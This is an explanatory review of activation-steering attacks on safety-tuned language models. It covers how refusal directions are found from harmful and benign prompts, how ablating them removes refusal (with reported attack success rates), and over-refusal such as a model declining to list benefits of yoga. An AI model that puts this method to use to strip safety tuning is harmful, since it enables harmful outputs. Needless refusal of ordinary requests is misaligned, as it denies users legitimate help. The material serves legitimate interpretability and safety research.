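# Activation steering attacks on safety-tuned language models, and whether benign prompts must be sampled

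## What is a steering attack, and what counts as a faithful answer?

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Researchers use them to make models more truthful, shift their tone, or study how they represent an idea. A steering attack uses them to make a safety-tuned model answer harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

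Most steering attacks start by comparing harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, with benign prompts, which it should answer. The attacker only wants answers to the harmful prompts, so it is reasonable to ask what the benign ones are for and whether the attack could work without them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, which then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that, in the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*,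 one layer does this (with token positions left out):

x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) includes experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose activations each have 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

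Since the stream is a running sum, a change at a middle layer carries into all the layers above it. Attention also spreads the change to later tokens, so a small edit in one place can alter a whole answer.

### The basic edit

The simplest form of steering is one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activation, v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation along v, and a negative α pushes it the other way. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) write four methods in exactly this form in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a test suite for steering. The methods differ in where v comes from, and once v and the layer are fixed, only α can vary.

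This example illustrates the edit with invented numbers, using a toy model whose activations have three numbers each. Let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. An activation's position along v is then 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. Suppose the model tends to refuse when that position is high.

| Activation before | α | Activation after | Position along v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
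| Harmful prompt, (3, 4, 2) | −2 | (1.8, 2.4, 2) | 5 → 3 |
| Harmful prompt, (3, 4, 2) | −5 | (0, 0, 2) | 5 → 0 |
| Benign prompt, (1, 0.5, 2) | +4 | (3.4, 3.7, 2) | 1 → 5 |
| Benign prompt, (1, 0.5, 2) | −5 | (−2, −3.5, 2) | 1 → −4 |

With α = −5, the harmful prompt's activation loses its entire component along v and keeps the rest. Removing the part of an activation that lies along a given direction is called ablation. Adding 4 to the benign prompt moves it to the harmful prompt's original position along v, so the toy model would now refuse an ordinary request. In the bottom row, the shift that exactly cancels the harmful prompt's position sends the benign prompt well past zero, to a position that may never occur without steering. Ablation avoids this overshoot because it sets α separately for every activation. It would subtract only 1 from the benign prompt, leaving it at (0.4, −0.3, 2).

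*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) describes the usual trade-off in choosing a steering strength, where a weak push fails to change the answer and a strong one makes the text incoherent. The change in behaviour can also be abrupt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards various personas and found regions where a slight increase in strength flipped the model's behaviour almost entirely.

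### Safety tuning and refusal

After its first round of training, a language model will continue any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, usually in several rounds, to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Some use fine-tuning alone, while others also optimise the model towards responses that people prefer. Arditi and colleagues studied both kinds of model.

Refusals tend to contain the same stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so researchers can detect them with a simple text search. An answer without these phrases may be a real answer to the harmful request, but it may also be nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored every answer a second time with a judge, a separate model (Llama Guard 2) that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

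The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses benign prompts. Either training or steering can cause it.

### From changing the subject to removing refusal

People edited activations to control text before 2023, but the early methods were laborious. One method trained a separate classifier for each desired attribute of the text. Another, from 2022, ran an optimisation to find each steering vector. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and added the difference to the activations of an unrelated prompt. With this steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2%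 without steering.

The original technique estimated a direction from a single pair of prompts, which is weak evidence. According to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), it did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the choice of prompt. That paper instead averaged over a dataset of contrasting pairs, which is still the common practice.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) set out a broader programme of finding directions for concepts such as honesty, emotion or harmfulness, then using them both to read what a model represents and to control it. Two of its experiments bear directly on attacks. In one, steering Llama-2-Chat-13B towards happiness raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0% to 100%, while steering it towards sadness left compliance at 0%. The happiness direction was not designed to affect refusal.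 The other experiment tested a defence, adding a harmfulness direction to Vicuna-13B. Against an attack that appends a nonsense suffix to the prompt, the share of harmful instructions the model rejected rose from 16% to 81%. But on prompts without the suffix, the share of benign instructions it followed fell from 94% to 86%.

Wang and Shu then treated steering explicitly as an attack. They built their vectors from the difference between a safety-tuned model and a version without the tuning, and used them to target truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness in turn.

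Most later work builds on a 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues, who examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference in means (the average activation over harmful prompts minus the average over benign ones) and picked out a single refusal direction. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B answered that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

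They also showed that one can write the same ablation permanently into a model's weights, with mathematically identical results. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. Llama-2 7B reached only 23% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but 80% without it. So "a single direction" is a good first description of refusal, but probably not a complete one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

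### Faithful and unfaithful answers

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) presents an attack on 12 hardened models, which are safety-tuned models with further training to resist attacks. It classifies a steered model's answers as faithful or "faithless" rather than harmful or safe. In the paper, a faithful answer does what the prompt asks, and any other response is faithless, whether it is a refusal, an evasion, an off-topic reply or gibberish.

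If a prompt asks for help with a crime, working help counts as a faithful answer and a polite refusal does not, because "faithful" does not imply approval.

The second category is broad because hardened models do not all refuse in words. Circuit breaking, for example, is a defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful prompts, so the model produces incoherent text instead of an apology. Chen and colleagues considered a narrower definition, under which an answer is unfaithful if it resembles the model's usual behaviour on forbidden prompts. They rejected it because that behaviour differs between models, so each model would need its own judge.

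In practice, an imperfect judge decides whether an answer is faithful. Chen and colleagues use one that scores answers from 0 to 1. They report that a detailed disclaimer, which is unfaithful, may score 0.4, while the opening of a long faithful answer, cut off by the length limit, may score only 0.2. They keep only the answers with clearly high or clearly low scores. A "faithful" label in their data therefore means that the judge scored the answer clearly high, which doesn't guarantee that the answer did what the prompt asked.

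With these definitions a steering attack and its side effect fit in a small table:

| Prompt | Answer without steering | Answer that steering can produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Unfaithful: the model refuses | Faithful: the model does what the prompt asks |
| Benign | Faithful: the model does what the prompt asks | Unfaithful: a refusal, an off-topic reply or gibberish |

The top row is the attack, and the bottom row is damage unless someone wants the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues produced both rows with one direction, removing it for the top row and adding it for the bottom. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that the vectors that make models refuse benign requests also make them comply with harmful ones. The direction does not have to concern refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an audit of contrastive activation addition, found that steering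 vectors changed how often jailbreaks succeeded and raised the number of false refusals on benign prompts.

The middle column is an idealisation. R2D2, one of the hardened models that Chen and colleagues attacked, often says it cannot help even when the prompt is benign. If such a model gives an unfaithful answer to a benign prompt, an investigator cannot attribute the answer to steering without first checking how the model responds unsteered.

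### Other meanings of "faithfulness"

Several papers on steering use "faithful" to mean something else. The most confusing case is *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026), which calls steering faithful when it leaves benign answers unchanged. The paper compares each steered answer with the unsteered one and counts it as rewritten if the similarity of the two strings is below 0.5. By this measure, one standard ablation rewrote up to 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to benign prompts.

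Most of the rewritten answers were no worse than the originals. When a judge compared steered and unsteered versions, the net preference for the unsteered one stayed within 10 points in 23 of 24 combinations of model and direction. Dang and Ngo count an answer that explains the same thing in other words as unfaithful, while Chen and colleagues count it as faithful. Conversely, if steering fails and the model repeats its refusal of a harmful prompt word for word, the answer is faithful in Dang and Ngo's sense because it matches the original exactly, but unfaithful in Chen and colleagues' sense because it does not do what the prompt asks.

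Two further uses of "faithful" are easier to keep apart. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how closely steering reproduces the activations that an instruction in the prompt would have caused. Ding and colleagues' FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability, meaning whether a method, at one fixed strength, controls the model, preserves its other abilities and still works when the wording changes. From here on, "faithful" and "unfaithful" have the meanings Chen and colleagues give them.

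### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters are public, has this access, as does a company that runs its own model on its own servers. The technical demands are modest. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change the outputs of the model's layers but has no example answers to harmful requests and cannot compute gradients, which training and many stronger attacks rely on.

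A user who only sends text to a chatbot cannot steer it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) points out that the provider keeps control of the weights and the software that runs them, and can watch for misuse and update its protections. The same paper describes a dilemma for open models, where whatever lets a well-meaning operator steer a model towards safer behaviour also lets a malicious one steer it towards less safe behaviour.

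Steering attacks can still affect ordinary users. Wang and Shu describe an attacker who steers an open model and then offers it to the public through a web service or a model-sharing site. The user sees a normal chat window and an unaltered prompt. According to *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), platforms such as Hugging Face also host many ready-made steering vectors, so a person who runs a model may load one made by a stranger.

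*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no text prompt can put a model in the same internal state as steering does. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. If a steering vector moves one of these points, the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Even a vector built to force a match at one token loses the match at the next. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model's internal functions are smooth in a particular technical sense and that its training began from random weights.

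Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not evidence of a weakness that text-only users can exploit. I think their theorem applies only to the internal state, and does not rule out that some prompt leads to the same harmful answer by another route. The suffix attack on Vicuna-13B used only text. Bigelow and colleagues could move a model towards the same persona with either examples in the prompt or steering, and the two effects were additive. A steering result is therefore good evidence about what an open model will do when someone controls it, but it shows very little about whether text-only users can exploit a closed chatbot.

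### Three uses of benign prompts

The question of whether benign prompts "must be sampled" sounds like one question, but researchers use these prompts for three separate jobs.

Benign prompts can help to find a steering direction. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on benign prompts from the average on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues computed these averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave them one candidate direction for each layer and token position they looked at. They used further harmless instructions to choose among the candidates. A good candidate had to induce refusal of harmless requests when added to the activations, and otherwise leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

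Samples can help refine an existing steering direction. The investigator steers the model with a first attempt, looks at how it answers, and uses the results to correct the direction. Sampling here means collecting activations from the steered model, using harmful prompts, benign prompts or both. Chen and colleagues use only harmful prompts, for reasons related to how much a steered answer can reveal.

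Finally, benign prompts can test what a finished direction does. Dang and Ngo measured attack success on 240 harmful prompts, then measured side effects on 100 benign prompts that had not been used to find the direction. Even an attacker who found a direction without benign prompts would need them to check whether the steered model could still answer ordinary questions.

A paper can therefore use benign prompts in one step of an attack but not in another. Chen and colleagues compute the first version of their direction from harmful and benign prompts together. Their appendix on why they do not sample activations from benign prompts applies only to how they refine that direction.

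## How is a steering direction found, and what do benign prompts add?

Difference in means and linear probes are the two usual ways to find a steering direction by comparing harmful and benign prompts.

### Difference in means

For a chosen layer and token position, the investigator averages the activations over a harmful set H and a benign set B, then subtracts:

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) − (1/|B|) Σ x(q), with p running over H and q over B

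Here x(p) is the activation for prompt p, and |H| and |B| are the numbers of prompts in H and B. The vector r has a direction, the line along which the two averages differ, and a length, the distance between them. Many papers keep only the direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, averages over 450 prompts of each kind and divides r by its length to get r̂, which has length 1.

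Subtracting the average activation on benign prompts from the average on harmful prompts cancels whatever the two groups share. Every prompt passes through the same chat template, most are in English, and nearly all ask for something. These features affect the activations but have nothing to do with refusal, and an average over harmful prompts alone would include their effects.

The token position is usually in the chat template, among the fixed markers that follow the user's instruction. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. The best position varies between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used 128 harmful prompts and 128 from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, and the best direction came from a different layer and token in each of their three models.

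### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds an offset:

f(x) = w·x + b

A positive score means one class, such as "harmful", and a negative score means the other. Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labelled examples. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), pass the score through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns it into a probability. The weight vector w has as many numbers as the activation, so an investigator can use it as a steering direction.

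The difference in means depends only on the two averages. A probe's weights also depend on the spread within each group, so it may give little weight to a feature that varies widely among the harmful prompts. But a probe has thousands of weights and is often trained on only a hundred or so examples, so many different weight vectors fit the data equally well. In each of 50 repetitions, Chen and colleagues drew 100 pairs of prompts at random, trained probes on half of them and tested on the other half. Test accuracy was unstable across repetitions, especially in the early layers.

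### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Each activation has three numbers, which measure how strongly the model tends toward refusal, how closely the prompt concerns computer security, and some feature that all prompts share. The harmful prompts all ask for help breaking into computers.

| | Harmful | Benign, everyday topics | Benign, computer security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | (3, 6, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 5, 2) |
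| Prompt 2 | (5, 7, 2) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 6, 3) |
| Prompt 3 | (4, 5, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 7, 1) |
| Prompt 4 | (4, 6, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 6, 2) |
| Average | (4, 6, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 6, 2) |

With everyday benign prompts, the difference in means is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the means removes the shared feature, as intended, but the direction contains more topic than refusal. With benign prompts about computer security, the difference is (3, 0, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0, 0), which contains only refusal. Without benign prompts, the only candidate is the harmful average, (4, 6, 2), which still contains the shared feature.

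The choice of benign set changes what ablation removes. Suppose a harmless question about computer security has activation (1, 6, 2). Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) turns it into (−2.24, 1.68, 2), which loses most of the topic, so the model might answer a different question. Ablating (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 6, 2), which keeps the topic.

Probes have the same problem. A probe that uses only the topic, with score "topic minus 4", and one that uses only refusal, with score "refusal minus 2.5", both separate the harmful prompts from the everyday ones perfectly, so those eight examples give no reason to prefer either. The topic probe wrongly flags all four benign security prompts as harmful, while the refusal probe classifies them correctly.

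### What else differs between harmful and benign prompts

Real prompt sets have this problem too. Arditi and colleagues' harmful instructions concern topics such as computer viruses, phishing and assault. Their harmless ones include requests for the syntax of a sentence, a Memorial Day speech and two benefits of going to college. The groups differ in whether the model refuses them, but also in subject, danger and ethics. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" may instead represent "harm" or "danger", or may have no simple label.

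According to Chen and colleagues, the same set of harmful and benign prompts can train a judge of faithfulness, a judge of ethics, or a judge that distinguishes cakes from bombs. They think this confound is hard to avoid because a clean contrast would need harmful prompts that the model answers, and a well-trained model answers hardly any. Their remedy, covered in a later section, is to add activations from steered runs on the same prompts.

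Changing the harmful set also changes the direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* trained a separate probe for each of 55 narrow categories of harm, comparing ten prompts from the category with a baseline of ten Alpaca prompts. The probes were highly accurate and supplied 55 directions. Refusal may also involve several directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports.

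Wording is another possible confound. XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, pairs safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, so a safe prompt might be about how to "kill a Python process". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on these prompts and compared them with a classifier given only the text. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on prompts from other sources, where the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. So even with a benign set full of alarming words, the probes still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

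The model's refusals seem to depend more on actual harm than on alarming wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted 480 prompts into four equal groups by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. In a regression on both factors, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9. The direction associated with refusal was also closer to the direction for harmful content than to the one for alarming words.

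Harmful prompts may also differ from benign ones in how much they involve logic or code. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-2B, the ordinary harmful-minus-harmless vector had a cosine of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

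A steering direction that mixes refusal with other signals can still work as an attack, because removing it weakens refusal as long as it contains enough of the refusal signal. A successful attack is therefore good evidence that the direction contains some refusal signal, but not that it contains nothing else.

### Benign prompts matched by topic

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that choosing benign prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones made the results worse, although the worked example suggests it would help.

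He sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts for each. For the hacking category, for example, he wrote prompts about defending networks. For comparison, he drew 400 harmless prompts without regard to topic. With both sets of harmless prompts, he extracted a direction for each category using a clustering method that is related to the difference in means but more complex. He then removed the directions from Qwen 3.5 2B one layer at a time.

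Before the edit, the model refused all ten test prompts. Using unmatched benign prompts to find the direction reduced refusals to zero at six layers, but with matched ones the model always refused at least nine prompts. When Petrov also made the matched directions perpendicular to one another, the model refused all ten in every reported setting.

The gap between zero and nine or ten is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiment is small. Zero refusals out of ten is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 25%. Petrov tested one model with 2 billion parameters, and about three-quarters of its layers use a different kind of attention from the models in earlier work. The comparison also changed more than the topic, because the unmatched version used one shared benign average and seven directions, while the matched version used a separate average for each category and nine directions.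 A classifier also found that many prompts in the unmatched set touched on the harmful categories.

Petrov's explanation is that matching cancels the topic and leaves a short vector, whose removal changes the activations by less than their normal variation. The matched vector was about ten times shorter than the unmatched one.

But ablation, as Arditi and colleagues define it, does not depend on length:

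x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The formula uses only r̂. In the worked example, (3, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0) both give r̂ = (1, 0, 0), so removing either has the same effect. Length matters only if the software uses r without normalising it. A vector ten times shorter would then remove a hundredth as much, and the result would reflect the choice of scale instead of the quality of the direction.

The perpendicular version is even harder to explain by length, because singular value decomposition, the standard method for producing such vectors, gives each one length 1. Petrov says this step spread the refusal signal thinly over nine directions, but fully removing those directions removes everything in the space they span, no matter how the signal is divided among them.

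Noise is a more plausible reason for a short difference in means to fail. An average over a limited set of prompts has random error that does not shrink when the true difference does, so a short difference in means can point largely in a random direction. Matched prompts, such as those about penetration testing, may also trigger the refusal signal slightly, so subtracting them would remove part of the signal the investigator wants.

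Neither idea fully accounts for the result. Petrov built 18 pairs of prompts, each pair on the same topic with one prompt refused and one answered, and measured how well each set of directions aligned with the differences between them. The unmatched directions scored 68.9% and the perpendicular matched ones 60.2%, a modest gap compared with the difference between zero refusals and ten.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests that a vector does not need a large topic component to have an effect. The study used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter, so the topic cancelled exactly, but adding the resulting vectors changed attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points. This does not refute Petrov's measurement, because the vectors targeted traits such as openness or self-awareness, not refusal, and the study added them instead of ablating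 them.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses another way to hold the topic constant for the steering methods it compares itself with. It takes 100 harmless Alpaca prompts and follows each with 100 different refusals and 100 different agreements to help, giving 10,000 examples of each kind. Computing the difference in means then requires no harmful prompts. The likely drawback is that the resulting direction captures the wording of a refusal more than the model's decision to refuse.

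### Contrasts within harmful prompts

Another way to control for harm is to leave benign prompts out. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, present a defence that steers a model towards refusing and then suggesting a safe alternative. They sampled 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, and split the harmful prompts by what the unsteered model did with them:

v_ref = average over refused harmful prompts − average over answered harmful prompts

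The refused and answered prompts are both harmful, so subtracting their averages should cancel much of the danger and ethics. In the worked example, four answered prompts about breaking into computers might average (1, 6, 2), which would give the pure refusal direction (3, 0, 0) without any benign prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also compares refused with non-refused BeaverTails prompts. It tests the resulting vector by adding it where the model had complied and removing it where the model had refused.

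The main drawback is that the model must answer enough harmful prompts to form the second group. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 75% of the BeaverTails prompts, which left plenty. But Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.2% of AdvBench, a set of 520 more blatant requests, leaving only about four. Chen and colleagues wanted to attack hardened models, which would probably answer even fewer.

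The topic confound can also return in a weaker form. The prompts a model answers are probably milder than the ones it refuses, or concentrated in certain subjects, so the contrast may still measure the severity of the request. Kwon and colleagues use their vector to strengthen refusal, so their results do not show how well it would remove refusal.

Testing the defence still required benign prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts both with and without the defence, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.6% without the defence to 74.3% with it.

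### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, but they can also refuse a harmless prompt or answer a harmful one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the chat template, they grouped instead by whether the model refused. This suggests that the model detects harm first and determines whether to refuse while processing the template. Consistent with that, removing the template tokens after the instruction cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96% to 59%.

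Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position:

v_harmful = average(harmful) − average(harmless), at the end of the instruction

v_refuse = average(refused) − average(accepted), at the end of the template

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. When added to harmless prompts, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

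A refusal alone doesn't show whether the model now judges the prompt harmful or is just more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless prompt, the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now considered the prompt harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

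This approach still needs benign prompts, or something like them, to find both directions. It also needs prompts that the model handles wrongly, which are scarce for a good model. But it may help explain why crude contrasts work so well in attacks. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues' evidence suggests that refusal is stronger than harmfulness. A badly matched set of prompts can still give a useful refusal direction if the activations come from tokens like these.

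### Choosing among candidate directions

Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction, so Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless held-out prompts.

To save time, they did not generate full answers. They took the probability P that the model's next token would begin a typical refusal, such as "I cannot", and converted it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A value above zero means that the model is more likely than not to start with a refusal. Their checks were as follows:

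| Check | What it measures | Held-back prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass | How far ablating the direction lowers the odds of refusal | Harmful |
| Induce | Whether adding the direction makes refusal more likely than not | Benign |
| Side effects | How much ablating the direction shifts the model's next-token probabilities | Benign |
| Depth | Whether the direction comes from a layer too close to the output | None |

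They discarded any candidate that failed one of the last three checks, then chose the remaining candidate with the best bypass score. The depth rule guards against directions whose ablation merely stops the model from producing the word "I". They measured side effects with KL divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when the two are identical.

Benign prompts matter because a direction that reduces the model to gibberish would also get a good bypass score. Cristofano's results on Qwen3-VL-4B show that a test on harmful prompts can miss a large difference between vectors. Ablating either the ordinary vector or a version cleaned of unrelated concepts brought refusals down to 0%, but the KL divergence on ordinary text was 2.09 for the ordinary vector and 0.04 for the cleaned one.

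Testing a direction by intervention also gives stronger evidence than a good statistical fit. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) acknowledges that it validated its own probe only by correlation, and gives this as the main reason for reporting the model's behaviour instead of a mechanism. Directions with low cosine similarity can still work in similar ways. Cheng and colleagues compared a difference in means with directions learned by two kinds of training, and found cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them, but the directions acted through largely the same parts of the model.

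Some of the directions that Arditi and colleagues selected passed these checks only narrowly. For Llama-3 70B, the average log-odds after adding the direction was 0.13, barely above even odds, compared with 7.7 for Llama-3 8B. The directions for Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B were within 10% of the limit on side effects.

When Chen and colleagues reran the procedure with 100 pairs of prompts instead of 160, no candidate direction passed the filters in five of seven ordinary safety-tuned models. These five included Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B, for which Arditi and colleagues had found a direction. More data did not reliably help, since the procedure succeeded on one hardened model with 100 pairs but failed with 871. Chen and colleagues blame the filtering and suggest looser criteria. Their own attack, which does not use these filters, worked on all five models where the procedure had found nothing,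 so the procedure's failure to find a direction does not show that a model is safe from steering.

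## Why do some directions control refusal better than others?

Arditi and colleagues had to test every candidate direction because a direction can separate the activations of harmful and benign prompts without affecting the model's behavior. Its effect depends on how later layers use those activations, so removing a feature they don't use changes nothing.

### Separation without control

In this invented example, each activation has two numbers. The toy model refuses whenever the first is above 2.5, and its later layers don't use the second.

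| | Harmful | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Prompt 2 | (5, 1.1) | (2, 0.1) |
| Prompt 3 | (7, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Prompt 4 | (5, 0.9) | (2, −0.1) |
| Average | (5, 1) | (2, 0) |

The first number controls refusal but doesn't perfectly separate harmful and benign prompts, since one benign prompt scores 4 and one harmful prompt scores only 3. The second number separates them perfectly. The group averages are about 2 within-group standard deviations apart on the first number and 14 on the second.

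Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates two groups. When the numbers are uncorrelated, as here, it divides each difference in means by the variance within the groups, giving (3/2, 1/0.005) = (1.5, 200), which is almost entirely the second number. Ablating this direction turns the average harmful activation (5, 1) into about (4.99, −0.04), and the toy model still refuses. Ablating the plain difference in means, (3, 1), turns it into (0.2, −0.6), and the model answers.

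Dang and Ngo found a similar pattern in real models. On Gemma-2-9B, an LDA direction told harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the difference in means. They then ablated several directions and measured attack success on 240 harmful prompts:

| Direction removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.7% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
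| Random | 12.5% | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| LDA | 23.8% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Difference in means | 51.2% | 32.1% | 15.4% |

LDA was the least effective of the fitted directions in this comparison. It beat a random direction, though by only about two prompts on Gemma. The experiment used one set of calibration prompts per model and edited only the last layer, where a direction can affect only the next token's scores. The LDA direction mostly moved the scores of tokens unrelated to refusal. Later layers would process an edit made at a middle layer, so the ranking could differ there.

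Directions other than the one that separates harmful from benign prompts can also control refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* computed a "compliant persona" direction, which had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, only 42% of the outputs counted as real compliance, while 56% were labeled degenerate, which includes incoherent and partially leaking answers.

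The paper concludes that the persona direction does not simply cancel the refusal direction. The low cosine is weak evidence for this, because 18% of a large push can still be large. Better evidence comes from removing the persona direction again further up the model. Removing it two layers after the edit restored refusals to 85.9%, but removing it four layers after restored them only to 49.8%, probably because the push had by then spread into other directions.

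### Can several directions each control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating one direction is usually enough to stop a model from refusing. Their result does not show that only one such direction exists.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. They adjusted a direction until it had three effects: ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse benign ones, and ablating it left the answers to benign prompts nearly unchanged. Optimising for the last two requires benign prompts. Ablation lowered all seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions than with the difference in means.

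They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Here b₁ to b_N are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane. The λs cannot be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

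A threshold is enough to explain how two perpendicular directions can each switch off refusal, even though ablating one leaves the activation's position along the other unchanged. Suppose a toy model refuses when an activation's positions along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 5, and a harmful prompt sits at (4, 4). Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 4), which adds up to only 4, so the model answers. Ablating b₂, or any mixture of the two inside the cone, also makes the model answer. But ablating b₁ − b₂, which lies outside the cone, changes nothing, because the prompt has no component along it.

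To test the cones, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had low attack success rates, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

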